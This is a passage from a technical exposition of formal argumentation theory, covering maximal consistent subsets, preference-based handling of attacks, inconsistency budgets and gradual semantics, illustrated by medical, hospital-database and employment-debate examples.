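If we add f, "the patient has a fever", to the allergy base, the maximal consistent subsets are {x, y, f}, {x, x→¬y, f} and {y, x→¬y, f}. Only f is free, so the grounded extension yields f and what follows from it. Rescher and Manor's method also yields "x or y" (there was a rash or there is no allergy), since each of these subsets contains x or y.

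However, no single argument for "x or y" belongs to all three stable extensions. An argument from x is missing from the third, and an argument from y is missing from the second. Whether a skeptical reasoner accepts "x or y" therefore depends on whether the reasoner requires the same conclusion in every extension or the same argument, a distinction Arieli, Borg and Straßer make in *Characterizations and Classifications of Argumentative Entailments*. Requiring the same argument yields only the free consequences under stable semantics, as it does under grounded semantics.

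### Amgoud and Besnard's objection

If the extensions can be read off the maximal consistent subsets, it is not clear why anyone should build the graph. Amgoud and Besnard turn this doubt into a general objection. They prove that if a conflict-dependent attack relation satisfies the postulates under stable semantics, there is at least one stable extension and each one corresponds to a maximal consistent subset. There are then two possibilities:

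- Every maximal consistent subset has its own extension. The graph then gives the same conclusions as Rescher and Manor's method.
- Some of the subsets have no extension. The graph then favours the others without a reason.

The allergy base shows that the second case can be serious. Suppose an attack relation gave no extension for {x, x→¬y}, the only subset in which the patient is allergic. The other two subsets both contain y, so a skeptical reasoner would conclude that the patient is not allergic, although nothing in the base justifies that conclusion.

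Preferred semantics either gives the same results or adds the risk that the premises of an extension are consistent but not maximal. The grounded extension may also contain more than the arguments built from free premises. Amgoud and Besnard prove that when it does, the system accepts one formula of some minimal conflict but not another. They conclude that Dung's framework is problematic for deductive logics.

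They also claim that defence is unnecessary because maximal conflict-free sets would work as well. This is true if every minimal conflict has two formulas, but not in general. In the allergy base, the three one-premise arguments are conflict-free, so some maximal conflict-free set contains them all and has inconsistent conclusions. Only the requirement of defence excludes it. Vesic proves that no conflict-dependent relation can make every conflict-free set consistent, and criticises an earlier version of Amgoud and Besnard's work for assuming one that does. The rest of the objection still holds, since one can compute the maximal consistent subsets directly from the base.

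Because of this match, argumentation also shares a weakness of the older method, whose conclusions depend on how people write the information down. Amgoud and Besnard give the example of a base with two formulas, "it is sunny" and "it is not sunny and the temperature is 18 degrees". Each formula on its own is a maximal consistent subset, and the temperature follows from only one of them, so the system does not accept it. If we split the second formula into its two halves, which report the same facts, the temperature becomes a free premise and the system accepts it.

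### How far the replies reach

In *Beyond Maxi-Consistent Argumentation Operators*, Vesic and van der Torre (2012) reply that a system need not return either all the maximal consistent subsets or an arbitrary selection. They describe a large class of systems that satisfy basic postulates such as consistency and closure, but whose extensions do not match the maximal consistent subsets. The postulates therefore do not force a match, although this does not show that the results of these systems are better.

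A selection is arbitrary only if there is no reason for it, so the strength of the reply depends on the reason for the selection. For instance, the base {p, q, ¬p∧¬q} has the maximal consistent subsets {p, q} and {¬p∧¬q}. A system might prefer {p, q} because p and q each appear in one minimal conflict, while ¬p∧¬q appears in two. That would be sensible if p and q came from independent witnesses, but not if one unreliable witness had supplied both. Information about the sources gives a better reason. *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (Roos, 2024), a reworded version of a 1992 paper, extends Rescher's approach with an ordering of the premises by reliability. When a contradiction appears, the system removes the least reliable premise involved.

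Vesic also raises the possibility of systems whose results no collection of subsets can express. In such a system, an extension might contain an argument from some premises to one conclusion but omit an argument from the same premises to another. Vesic leaves open how to define a useful system of this kind. Any such system would have to violate at least one of Amgoud and Besnard's postulates, since an extension that satisfies them all contains every argument that its premises support.

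Changing the logic or the attack relation does less to answer the objection. Arieli and colleagues study a wide range of logics, including classical, intuitionistic and modal ones, and do not require arguments to have consistent or minimal premises. When attacks target single premises, the preferred and stable extensions still match the maximal consistent subsets, so the objection extends to more logics.

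The match fails when arguments can attack several premises jointly, but so does consistency, as the previous section showed. Arieli, Borg and Straßer (2020) find in *Tuning Logical Argumentation Frameworks* that such systems also violate closure. Adding a conclusion to the base as a premise can also change what these systems conclude. In one example in *Characterizations and Classifications of Argumentative Entailments*, the system accepts s but not t. If the user then adds s as a premise, the system accepts t as well.

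The same work identifies a failure in grounded semantics. The system accepts p from the base {p}, but no longer does if the user adds the unrelated premises q and not-q. These contradictory premises entail not-p, and the resulting argument attacks p. If attacks can target only single premises, no unattacked argument can rule it out. This violates *non-interference*, the postulate that unrelated information should make no difference. Requiring each argument's premises to be consistent prevents the failure, and so does a rule that lets the logical truth "not both q and not-q" attack every argument that uses both. The choice of attacks therefore matters even when the aim is to match the older method.

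Vesic defends argumentation as a way to explain conclusions. A doctor can see from an argument why the system accepts a conclusion, which a list of maximal consistent subsets does not show, and can then examine the counterarguments and the answers to them. The system may need only the part of the graph that concerns this conclusion, and where both methods give the same results, it can use whichever is faster. This is a good reason to use arguments, but in giving it Vesic concedes that they do not change the conclusions. Vesic does not test whether people find such explanations helpful.

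The match also depends on the graph containing every argument that the base supports, or an equivalent selection. In a debate, the graph contains only the arguments people have put forward, and the violin example in the previous section showed that a missing argument can change the result. Vesic defends such incomplete graphs as models of dialogues and of reasoners with limited time. A judge may well want to know who has won on the arguments presented, but finding out what the evidence supports requires adding the missing ones.

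The strongest reply is that defeasible rules can express one-way conflicts. In the ASPIC+ example from the previous section, the argument from glandular fever undercuts the inference from the rash to an allergy, and nothing attacks that argument.

We could express this in classical logic by adding two assumptions, n₁, which states that the rule about the rash applies in this case, and n₂, which states that the rule about glandular fever does. If the patient has glandular fever, n₂ implies not-n₁, but classical logic also lets us infer not-n₂ from n₁. Even if we treat the facts and rules as beyond dispute, {n₁} and {n₂} are both maximal consistent subsets of the assumptions, so a skeptical reasoner cannot choose between them. The classical version does not record that the glandular fever is an objection to the inference from the rash, and not the other way round.

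This reply does not rebut Amgoud and Besnard's criticism of argumentation systems based purely on deductive logic. Users of defeasible rules also have to check the postulates carefully, as the married bachelor example shows. Vesic leaves open whether a direct method that does not use arguments could reproduce the results of systems such as ASPIC+.

### Querying inconsistent databases and ontologies

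The match with maximal consistent subsets is sometimes an advantage. Databases often contain contradictory records, and a user may need an answer before anyone has corrected them. An *ontology* adds general rules about the categories in the data, such as "every nurse is a member of staff", and people usually trust these rules more than the individual records. Arieli and colleagues allow for this by dividing the premises into strict ones, which no argument may attack, and defeasible ones. The rules can be strict premises as long as they are consistent, and the records can be defeasible. Each stable extension then corresponds to a maximal set of records that is consistent with the rules, which database researchers call a *repair*.

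Suppose that a hospital has three records:

1. Ana is a nurse.
2. Ana is a surgeon.
3. Ben is a nurse.

Under the rules, nurses and surgeons are members of staff, and nobody is both a nurse and a surgeon. The first two records conflict, so there are two repairs, one with records 1 and 3 and the other with records 2 and 3.

Suppose a user asks who is on the staff. The answer includes Ben, because record 3 is free and every extension contains the argument from it. Ana is supported by an argument from record 1 in one extension and by an argument from record 2 in the other. She is therefore included if every extension must support the same conclusion, but not if every extension must contain the same argument for it. Grounded semantics also leaves her out, provided that each argument's premises must be consistent with the rules.

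| Query | Same conclusion in every stable extension | Grounded extension | At least one stable extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is on the staff? | Ana, Ben | Ben | Ana, Ben |
| Who is a nurse? | Ben | Ben | Ana, Ben |
| Who is a surgeon? | nobody | nobody | Ana |

The first column suits a query about who may enter the building, since Ana is a member of staff whichever record is wrong. The last column is useful for finding records to check, but combining its answers is unsafe. It lists Ana as both a nurse and a surgeon, although she is not both in any repair.

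The first column can take a long time to calculate because there may be many repairs. If k employees each have a pair of conflicting records like Ana's, there are 2ᵏ repairs, which is more than a million for 20 employees. The grounded answers depend only on the free records. In this example, a program can find the free records by comparing each employee's records, without listing any repairs.

Arieli and colleagues prove their results for propositional logic, which has no variables, so anyone applying them to a database must replace "every nurse is a member of staff" with a separate rule for each person. The arguments can then help the hospital correct its records. If someone asks why Ana is not among the confirmed surgeons, the system can present the argument from record 1 that she is a nurse and therefore not a surgeon, so the hospital knows which record to check.

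## Letting stronger arguments withstand weaker ones

The hospital in the last example cannot tell whether Ana is a nurse or a surgeon, because its system treats the two records as equally good. If one record came from the payroll office and the other from an old telephone list, most people would trust the payroll record. A *preference* expresses such a judgement by ordering arguments from stronger to weaker, without numbers. It may rank some arguments as equally strong and leave others uncompared.

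Preferences are especially useful in classical logic, where the extensions match the maximal consistent subsets and the logic gives no reason to favour any of them. Modgil and Prakken argue that argumentation can usefully resolve inconsistencies there only by using something outside the logic, such as preferences.

### Where the ordering comes from

An argument's strength can come from the certainty of its premises. Suppose we sort the knowledge base into levels, with the most certain formulas at level 1. Under the *weakest-link rule*, an argument has the level of its least certain premise, so a lower number means a stronger argument.

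In the six-argument example with the base {x, ¬y, x→y}, x means that the patient had a rash after taking penicillin, and y means that the patient is allergic to it. If the nurse photographed the rash, x is more certain than the other two formulas, so we can put x at level 1 and the others at level 2. Then a₁, which uses only x, is stronger than the other five arguments, which are equally strong because each has a level-2 premise. For example, a₄ uses x and ¬y, and the certainty of x does not make it stronger.

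An argument's strength can also come from the reliability of the speaker. An expert's argument that a violin is expensive because Stradivari made it is stronger than a three-year-old's claim that Stradivari didn't make it.

Arguments can also differ in the values they promote. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* describes two people who disagree about raising income tax. One says it would promote social equality, and the other says enterprise deserves its reward. Each can accept that the other has a sound point and still disagree, because they rank equality and enterprise differently. A *value-based framework* therefore assigns a value to each argument, and each audience supplies its own ranking of the values. This works best if people agree on which value an argument promotes. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021) offers some evidence that they do, reporting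 that participants in earlier research tended to assign the same or similar values to the same argument.

### Deleting attacks from weaker arguments

The standard way to use an ordering is to delete every attack whose target is stronger than its source. Amgoud and Vesic call such attacks *critical* and trace the idea to work by Simari and Loui in the early 1990s. Attacks remain between arguments that are equally strong or that the ordering doesn't compare. Dung's semantics then apply to the reduced graph.

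In a value-based framework, an attack fails if the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's. Suppose p attacks q, q attacks r, and r attacks p, like the three witnesses who discredit each other. Let p and q promote equality, and let r promote enterprise.

- If the audience ranks equality higher, r's attack on p fails. So p stands and defeats q, which leaves r without an accepted attacker. The preferred extension is {p, r}.
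- If the audience ranks enterprise higher, q's attack on r fails. So r stands and defeats p, which leaves q without an accepted attacker. The preferred extension is {q, r}.

The only preferred extension would be empty without values, but every audience accepts r once values are included, so Bench-Capon calls r *objectively acceptable*. The arguments p and q are *subjectively acceptable* because whether an audience accepts them depends on how it ranks the values. Bench-Capon shows that any cycle with at least two values has exactly one preferred extension for each ranking, and that this extension is never empty. People who rank values differently can therefore identify the arguments they must all accept.

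### How deletion produces contradictions

The extension {q, r} contains an argument and its attacker. This can be reasonable when the arguments concern values, because someone may believe in rewarding enterprise, but not at the expense of equality. When the arguments concern beliefs, an attack usually means the two cannot both be right.

The six-argument example shows the danger. In its graph, a₄, a₅ and a₆ attack each other, and a₄ also attacks a₃, a₅ attacks a₁, and a₆ attacks a₂. Only a₁ is stronger than the rest, so the only critical attack is the one from a₅ to a₁. After we delete it, a₄, a₅ and a₆ still attack each other, and a stable extension must contain exactly one of them. The three choices give:

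- {a₁, a₂, a₄}
- {a₁, a₃, a₆}
- {a₁, a₂, a₃, a₅}

The last extension supports x through a₁ and ¬x through a₅, so it implies that the patient both had a rash and did not. Before we applied the preference, every extension was consistent. Amgoud and Vesic explain in *A new approach for preference-based argumentation frameworks* that deleting an attack loses information. Here, the deleted attack was the only sign in the graph that a₁ and a₅ conflict.

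The problem does not arise if all attacks are symmetric, because deleting an attack in one direction leaves the attack in the other. But symmetric attacks violate consistency in classical logic for a different reason, as shown in the previous section.

Deletion can also affect arguments outside the original conflict. In an extended version of the violin example, one child denies that Stradivari made the violin. This denial attacks both the expert's argument and a second child's argument that the violin is solid because Stradivari made it. The first child also argues that the violin is uninteresting because it is not solid, and the second child's argument attacks this claim. If we delete the attack on the expert, the grounded extension contains the expert's argument and both of the first child's. The denial still defends the claim that the violin is uninteresting, even though it contradicts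 the expert.

### Reversing the attacks instead

Amgoud and Vesic propose reversing critical attacks. If a attacks b and b is stronger, they replace that attack with one from b to a. The two arguments remain in conflict, so no extension can contain both. In the extended violin example, the expert's argument now attacks the first child's denial. The grounded extension contains the expert's argument and the second child's, but neither of the first child's.

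In the six-argument example, a₁ now attacks a₅. Nothing attacks a₁, so every complete extension contains a₁ and excludes a₅. The remaining choice is between a₄ and a₆, which attack each other, so the stable extensions are {a₁, a₂, a₄} and {a₁, a₃, a₆}. Both are consistent, and both include an argument for the rash. Whether the patient is allergic remains open because the doctor's note and the textbook rule are equally certain.

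If the ordering ranks all arguments without ties and no argument attacks itself, reversal leaves exactly one stable extension. To find it, one accepts the strongest argument, rejects every argument in conflict with it, and repeats with the remaining arguments.

### The match with preferred subtheories

Brewka had already proposed a way to use levels of certainty without building arguments. His method takes a maximal consistent subset of level 1, adds as many formulas from level 2 as consistency allows, and continues through the remaining levels. Each possible result is a *preferred subtheory*. In the example, the method starts with {x} and can then add either ¬y or x→y, but not both. The preferred subtheories are therefore {x, ¬y} and {x, x→y}, the premises of the two extensions above. The third maximal consistent subset, {¬y, x→y}, is not a preferred subtheory because it omits x.

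Amgoud and Vesic prove that this match holds whenever the graph contains all the classical arguments, the attack relation is the narrower undercut, and arguments are ordered by the weakest-link rule. The stable extensions after reversal then correspond one-to-one to the preferred subtheories.

For one half of the match, suppose that S is a preferred subtheory and that an argument lies outside the extension S generates. That argument uses some premise φ that S omits. If φ is at level k, the formulas of S at levels 1 to k must entail not-φ, since otherwise S would include φ. These formulas therefore yield an argument against φ whose level is at most k. The outside argument uses φ, so its level is at least k and it is not stronger than its attacker. The attack is therefore not critical and remains after the repair.

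A finer ordering can resolve more conflicts. If we move the doctor's note ¬y to level 3, Brewka's method adds x→y before it reaches ¬y, which it then cannot add without contradiction. The only preferred subtheory is {x, x→y}, which implies that the patient is allergic.

This partly answers Amgoud and Besnard's objection that a system must either return every maximal consistent subset or favour some arbitrarily, because the certainty of the premises gives a reason to favour some. But Brewka's method finds the same subsets directly from the base, so in classical logic the graph still adds an explanation, not new conclusions.

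### The objection from ASPIC+

Modgil and Prakken agree that deleting attacks causes problems that need fixing, but they reject reversing them because this can rule out an argument that no other argument attacks. They attribute the problems to comparing whole arguments. ASPIC+ instead compares an attacker only with the premise or sub-argument it targets.

In the six-argument example, a₅ attacks a₁, a₄ and a₆ by denying x. All three attacks fail because x is more certain than the premises of a₅. When whole arguments were compared, the attack on a₄ succeeded because a₄ also uses the less certain premise ¬y, which a₅ does not dispute. Without these attacks, a₅ cannot defend itself against a₄ or a₆. The stable extensions are {a₁, a₂, a₄} and {a₁, a₃, a₆}, the same as with reversal. Modgil and Prakken prove that ASPIC+ also matches the preferred subtheories in general.

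The two approaches can disagree when arguments use defeasible rules. ASPIC+ allows a *last-link rule*, under which the strength of an argument depends on its last defeasible rule. One of Modgil and Prakken's examples has this structure, here with medical content:

- A: the patient is allergic, because a skin test was positive.
- B: the patient is not allergic, because there was no earlier reaction.
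- C: penicillin is suitable, because of B.

Suppose the rule about skin tests is stronger than the rule about earlier reactions, and the last rule in C is stronger than both. Then C is stronger than A, and A is stronger than B. A and B attack each other, and A also attacks C because C contains B.

If we compare whole arguments and delete critical attacks, A defeats B but not C, so we accept both that the patient is allergic and that penicillin is suitable. If we reverse critical attacks instead, C attacks A, so we accept B and C and conclude that the patient is not allergic. This result is consistent but equally poor, because the skin test is the better evidence. ASPIC+ compares A with B, the part of C that A attacks. A therefore defeats both B and C, and we accept only that the patient is allergic.

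This counts against reversal under the last-link rule, but not under the weakest-link rule that Amgoud and Vesic use, because C could not be stronger than B under that rule.

ASPIC+ also lets undercuts succeed regardless of preferences, because an undercut gives a reason for not drawing the inference. If glandular fever undercuts the step from a rash to an allergy, ranking the rule about rashes higher does not restore that step. Someone who doubts the diagnosis of glandular fever can instead attack the argument for it, and preferences then apply as usual. Amgoud and Vesic see the exemption for undercuts as a limitation, since a weak undercut can defeat a stronger argument.

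They also complain that ASPIC+ needs many complex conditions to guarantee basic properties. One of these conditions forbids orderings in which every member of a set of arguments is stronger than the counterargument built from the other members. In the six-argument example, such an ordering would make the attacks from a₅ on a₁, from a₆ on a₂ and from a₄ on a₃ fail, so the system could accept all three formulas. The weakest-link rule avoids this because the counterargument to the least certain formula is never weaker than its target.

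*On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation* (2026) considers four ways to apply preferences to a graph. Two are deletion and reversal. The other two keep a critical attack if the target does not attack back, and one of them also adds an attack in the opposite direction. The table shows what each method does to the six arguments, with ASPIC+ for comparison.

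| Method | Change to the graph | Stable extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | removes a₅→a₁ | {a₁, a₂, a₄}, {a₁, a₃, a₆}, {a₁, a₂, a₃, a₅} |
| Reversal | replaces a₅→a₁ with a₁→a₅ | {a₁, a₂, a₄}, {a₁, a₃, a₆} |
| Keeping one-way attacks | none | {a₁, a₂, a₄}, {a₁, a₃, a₆}, {a₂, a₃, a₅} |
| Making one-way attacks mutual | adds a₁→a₅ | {a₁, a₂, a₄}, {a₁, a₃, a₆}, {a₂, a₃, a₅} |
| ASPIC+ | removes a₅→a₁, a₅→a₄ and a₅→a₆ | {a₁, a₂, a₄}, {a₁, a₃, a₆} |

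The two methods that keep the attack avoid contradictions, but they also keep the extension in which there is no rash, so the photograph makes no difference.

Deletion nevertheless remains the most common method, according to *The Effect of Preferences in Abstract Argumentation Under a Claim-Centric View* (2022). It can also make it computationally harder to check whether a set of conclusions is acceptable. This check is usually easier when arguments with the same conclusion attack the same targets, and deletion can remove this regularity.

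The comparison used in ASPIC+ is the better choice when the system has the structure of each argument. If it has only the attacks and the ordering, as it might after recording a debate, it can't make that comparison, and reversal is safer than deletion for questions of belief. Reversal also lets an observer infer preferences. For example, someone who accepts the expert's argument about the violin and rejects the child's must regard the expert's as stronger. *An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation* (2024) studies how to find the preferences that would justify a given result.

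### Selecting among extensions

A second use of preferences is to choose between extensions after evaluating the graph. Amgoud and Vesic show that this is a separate task from repairing attacks.

Suppose there are four reports: the patient had a rash, had no rash, had a fever, and had no fever. The denial of the rash is more reliable than the report of the fever, and the denial of the fever is more reliable than the report of the rash. For each symptom, nobody can say whether the report or the denial is more reliable. Attacks arise only between reports about the same symptom, so none is critical, and neither deletion nor reversal changes anything. Each combination of symptoms gives a stable extension, so there are four. But the extension with both a rash and a fever is worse than the one with neither, because each of its reports is less reliable than one of the two denials. Selection therefore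 removes the extension with both symptoms and keeps the other three.

Selection cannot replace the repair of attacks either, because it can choose only from the extensions the graph has. In the violin graph with just two arguments, the only extension contains the child's argument, so selection cannot produce one that contains the expert's.

Even when there are several extensions, selection alone may give a bad result. Suppose that a and b attack each other, b attacks c, and c attacks d. Let a be stronger than b and d, and d stronger than c. The stable extensions are {a, c} and {b, d}. Selection favours {a, c} because a is stronger than both b and d. But this extension excludes d because c, a weaker argument, attacks it. Reversing the critical attacks first gives the single extension {a, d}. Amgoud and Vesic therefore repair the attacks first, then calculate the extensions and select among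 them.

The selection step needs a rule for comparing sets of arguments, and the ordering of individual arguments does not determine which rule to use. The examples above use the *democratic* rule, under which one set is at least as good as another if each argument found only in the second set is weaker than some argument found only in the first. The *elitist* rule instead requires each argument found only in the first set to be stronger than some argument found only in the second. Suppose that a is stronger than b, and c is not comparable with either. The elitist rule prefers {a} to {b, c}, but the democratic rule does not, because a is not stronger than c.

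### Ignoring a limited amount of attack

All these methods attach strength to arguments. *Weighted argument systems* (Dunne, Hunter and colleagues, 2010) instead attaches a number to each attack, indicating how reluctant the user would be to ignore it. In the paper's example, a family is deciding whether to buy a house. Argument h is that they should buy it because it is affordable, large enough and in a good location. Argument s is that they should not, because it has subsidence that would be too expensive to fix. Both arguments have well-supported premises, but s is a much stronger objection to h than h is to s.

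The user also sets an *inconsistency budget*, the total weight of attacks that he or she is willing to ignore. Suppose that the attack from s on h has weight 5 and the attack from h on s has weight 1. Ignoring different attacks within the budget gives different grounded extensions:

| Budget | Attacks that may be ignored | Possible grounded extensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | ∅ |
| 1 | h→s | ∅, {s} |
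| 5 | either attack, but not both | ∅, {s}, {h} |
| 6 | both attacks | ∅, {s}, {h}, {h, s} |

A budget of 0 gives Dung's ordinary framework, in which the two arguments block each other. Dunne and colleagues prefer solutions that need a smaller budget. Accepting s needs a budget of 1 and accepting h needs a budget of 5, so the family should not buy the house.

The same method can produce a stable extension where there was none. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) gives an example in which a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a. The first two attacks have a combined weight of 3, so a budget of 3 allows the user to ignore both. Only the attack from c on a remains, so {b, c} is a stable extension.

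However, b attacks c, so this extension contains a conflict, as does {h, s} in the house example. A budget therefore carries the same risk as deletion. If every attack in the six-argument example has weight 1, a budget of 1 is enough to ignore the attack from a₅ on a₁ and restore the extension that supports both x and ¬x.

Budgets also make the calculation harder, because a program may have to consider many combinations of attacks. A program can compute the ordinary grounded extension quickly. *ConArg* (2012), a paper on a software tool for such problems, notes that with a budget, checking whether an argument belongs to at least one of the possible grounded extensions is NP-complete.

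The weights also need justification. Ignoring two attacks of weight 1 counts the same as ignoring one attack of weight 2, so the weights must be on a scale where adding them makes sense. If we know only that an expert is more reliable than a child, we can reverse an attack, but we can't say how many children's objections would equal one of the expert's.

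## Calculating numerical strengths for arguments

To say how many objections from children equal one from an expert, we need numbers for the arguments and a rule for combining them, called a *gradual semantics*. Each argument a starts with an *initial strength* w(a) between 0 and 1, and the semantics uses a's attackers and supporters to calculate a *final strength* s(a) on the same scale. The initial strength can come from users' votes or from the same things as a preference, such as the reliability of the source, and the formulas are the same in each case.

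Scores are especially useful for choosing among options. Amgoud, Doder and Lagasquie-Schiex (2026) point out in *Gradual Semantics for Weighted Higher-Order Argumentation Frameworks* that an argument for a belief can fail completely once someone shows that a premise is false. An argument for hiring a job candidate, however, usually survives an objection, because a drawback makes the candidate less attractive but not worthless.

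### Two steps

Many gradual semantics work in two steps, a scheme that Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, credit to Mossakowski and Neuhaus:

1. *Aggregation* combines the final strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into one number.
2. *Influence* uses this number to raise or lower the argument's initial strength.

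The first step determines whether three weak objections add up to a strong one, and the second determines how far a given amount of opposition can lower an argument's score. In all the semantics below, an argument without attackers or supporters keeps its initial strength.

### Graphs with attacks only

In 2017, Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues, in *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks*, defined three semantics for graphs without supports. One of them extends the *h-categorizer*, which Besnard and Hunter had proposed in 2001 for acyclic graphs without initial strengths. Let S be the sum of the final strengths of a's attackers, M the largest of these strengths, and n the number of attackers whose initial strength is above 0. Then:

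- weighted h-categorizer: s(a) = w(a) / (1 + S)
- max-based: s(a) = w(a) / (1 + M)
- cardinality-based: s(a) = w(a) / (1 + n + S/n), where S/n counts as 0 if n = 0.

Suppose the target argument has initial strength 1. It has either one attacker of strength 0.9 or three of strength 0.3 each, and nothing attacks the attackers.

| Semantics | One attacker of 0.9 | Three attackers of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
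| h-categorizer | 1/1.9 = 0.53 | 1/1.9 = 0.53 |
| Max-based | 1/1.9 = 0.53 | 1/1.3 = 0.77 |
| Cardinality-based | 1/2.9 = 0.34 | 1/4.3 = 0.23 |

An argument's strength under the h-categorizer depends only on the total strength of its attackers, so enough weak attackers can reduce it as much as one strong attacker. This is reasonable if each objection adds something new.

Under the max-based semantics, only an argument's strongest attacker reduces its strength. Amgoud and colleagues recommend this for questions of expertise: if a winner of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, asserts something and three students deny it, we would probably believe the medallist. It also makes sense when weak objections may repeat each other, since adding them could count the same point more than once. An argument cannot lose more than half its initial strength under this formula.

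The cardinality-based semantics gives priority to the number of attackers and uses their average strength only to break ties. Two attackers of strength 0.01 therefore reduce an argument's strength to 1/3.01, slightly lower than the 1/3 that results from one attacker of strength 1. The paper's example is a debate about the best YouTuber, in which each viewer who follows a rival counts as an argument against a candidate. This amounts to counting votes, which would be a poor way to assess evidence.

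All three semantics also differ from Dung's in that defending an argument weakens the attacks on it but does not cancel them. Suppose that a has two attackers, each of which has an attacker of its own, while b has one attacker that nothing attacks. Every argument has initial strength 1. Dung's semantics accept a, because the attackers of its attackers defend it, and reject b. Under the h-categorizer, each attacker of a falls to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so a ends at 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, the same as b. The max-based semantics gives 0.67 for a and 0.5 for b. The cardinality-based semantics gives 0.30 for a and 0.33 for b, so the defended argument is weaker than the undefended one.

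Final strengths are not generally probabilities either. *Probabilistic argumentation frameworks* give each argument a probability of being present. Each combination of present arguments produces a graph, and an argument's probability of acceptance is the sum of the probabilities of the graphs in which a Dung-style semantics accepts it. If an argument is certain to be present and its only attacker is present with probability 0.9, it is accepted with probability 0.1, not 0.53. With n uncertain arguments, there may be 2ⁿ graphs to consider, so gradual semantics are usually much faster to compute.

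### Adding supports

A *quantitative bipolar framework* contains both attacks and supports, and every argument in it has an initial strength. Three of the four semantics that Alfano and colleagues compare use the same first step. They add up the final strengths of the supporters and subtract those of the attackers:

α = (sum over supporters) − (sum over attackers)

The fourth, DF-QuAD, calculates a combined strength for each side. If the arguments on one side have final strengths v₁, …, vₖ, their combined strength is

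1 − (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₖ),

or 0 if there are none. If these strengths are the probabilities that independent objections are sound, the combined strength is the probability that at least one of them is. It never exceeds 1, whereas a sum can grow without limit. DF-QuAD then subtracts the combined strength of the attackers from that of the supporters to get a number π between −1 and 1.

The second step differs in all four. Writing w for the initial strength of the argument and s for its final strength:

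- *DF-QuAD*: s = w(1 + π) if π ≤ 0, and s = w + (1 − w)π if π > 0. A negative π removes that fraction of the initial strength, and a positive π closes that fraction of the gap between w and 1.
- *Quadratic energy*: let E = α²/(1 + α²). Then s = w(1 − E) if α ≤ 0, and s = w + (1 − w)E if α > 0. The fraction E plays the same part as π in DF-QuAD, but it grows slowly when α is near 0.
- *Euler-based*: s = 1 − (1 − w²)/(1 + w·e^α), where e is about 2.718. If α = 0, this simplifies to w. As the attackers gain the upper hand, s falls towards w² but never reaches it.
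- *MLP-based*: s = σ(ln(w/(1 − w)) + α), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The formula resembles the calculation in a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network. It converts w into odds, multiplies the odds by e^α and converts the result back.

The DF in DF-QuAD stands for "discontinuity-free". An earlier method, QuAD, calculates one score from an argument's attackers and another from its supporters, and averages them if the argument has both. Suppose an argument with a starting score of 0.5 has one attacker with strength 0.9. QuAD gives it 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Adding a supporter with strength 0 makes the score jump to 0.275, because QuAD now averages 0.05 with the supporters' score of 0.5. DF-QuAD leaves the score at 0.05.

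### A worked example with supports

Alfano and colleagues illustrate the four semantics with a debate about jobs. The target argument, with initial strength 0.5, is that AI's effect on employment is uncertain, since automation may replace some tasks but create new roles. The attacker, with strength 0.9, is the argument that AI will cause massive job losses. One supporter, with strength 0.1, is that earlier technologies sometimes led to new forms of work. The other, with strength 0.2, is that technology complemented human labour in some studies. Nothing attacks or supports the attacker or the two supporters, so all three keep their initial strengths.

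For the first step, the sum is α = 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.6. In DF-QuAD, the supporters have a combined strength of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 and the attacker has 0.9, so π = 0.28 − 0.9 = −0.62. The second step then gives:

| Semantics | Calculation | Final strength |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.5 × (1 − 0.62) | 0.19 |
| Euler-based | 1 − 0.75/(1 + 0.5 × 0.549) | 0.41 |
| Quadratic energy | E = 0.36/1.36 = 0.265; 0.5 × (1 − 0.265) | 0.37 |
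| MLP-based | ln(0.5/0.5) = 0; 1/(1 + e^0.6) | 0.35 |

Alfano and colleagues print 0.62 for the MLP-based semantics, but their formula gives 0.35. A value above 0.5 is impossible here because a negative α always lowers an initial strength between 0 and 1. They use the example to show that different semantics can give opposite results, but with the corrected value all four semantics lower the score, DF-QuAD much further than the others.

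Most of this gap comes from the second step, where DF-QuAD removes 62% of the initial strength and quadratic energy removes 26%. The first step explains little of it, since −0.6 and −0.62 are almost the same. The Euler-based score could not have fallen below 0.5² = 0.25, however strong the opposition.

The first step matters more when there are several attackers. If three attackers of strength 0.3 replace the one of strength 0.9, the sum α stays at −0.6, so the other three scores do not change. Under DF-QuAD, the combined strength of the attackers drops from 0.9 to 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, and the final score rises from 0.19 to 0.31. DF-QuAD therefore lies between the h-categorizer, which gives the same score in both cases, and the max-based semantics, which counts only one of the weak attackers.

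Published versions of a formula can also differ. *Evaluation of arguments in weighted bipolar graphs* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2018) uses 2 in place of e in the formula now called Euler-based, which changes the result from 0.41 to 0.44. Anyone comparing scores from two programs should check which version each uses.

Alfano and colleagues also propose two semantics of their own, in which the effect depends on how one-sided the debate is. They multiply α by its absolute value and divide by the total strength of all attackers and supporters, or alternatively by the total of the stronger side. With the first option, the example gives δ = −0.6 × 0.6/1.2 = −0.3, half the size of α, because a quarter of the total strength is on the supporters' side. Their modified version of quadratic energy uses δ in place of α, which gives 0.46. Their other semantics, *drl*, simplifies to

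s = w + γδ/2,

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. The user chooses γ, which determines how much the attackers and supporters count relative to the initial strength. With γ = 1, the example gives 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35.

### The order of calculation

An argument's final strength depends on the final strengths of its attackers and supporters. In an acyclic graph, where no chain of attacks and supports leads back to its starting point, the calculation starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters. It then moves on to each argument once all of its attackers and supporters have their final strengths.

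Suppose that someone adds an argument x to the debate about jobs: earlier predictions of mass unemployment were wrong. It has initial strength 0.5 and attacks the prediction of job losses. With DF-QuAD, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Argument x and the two supporters keep their initial strengths of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2.
2. The prediction of job losses falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45.
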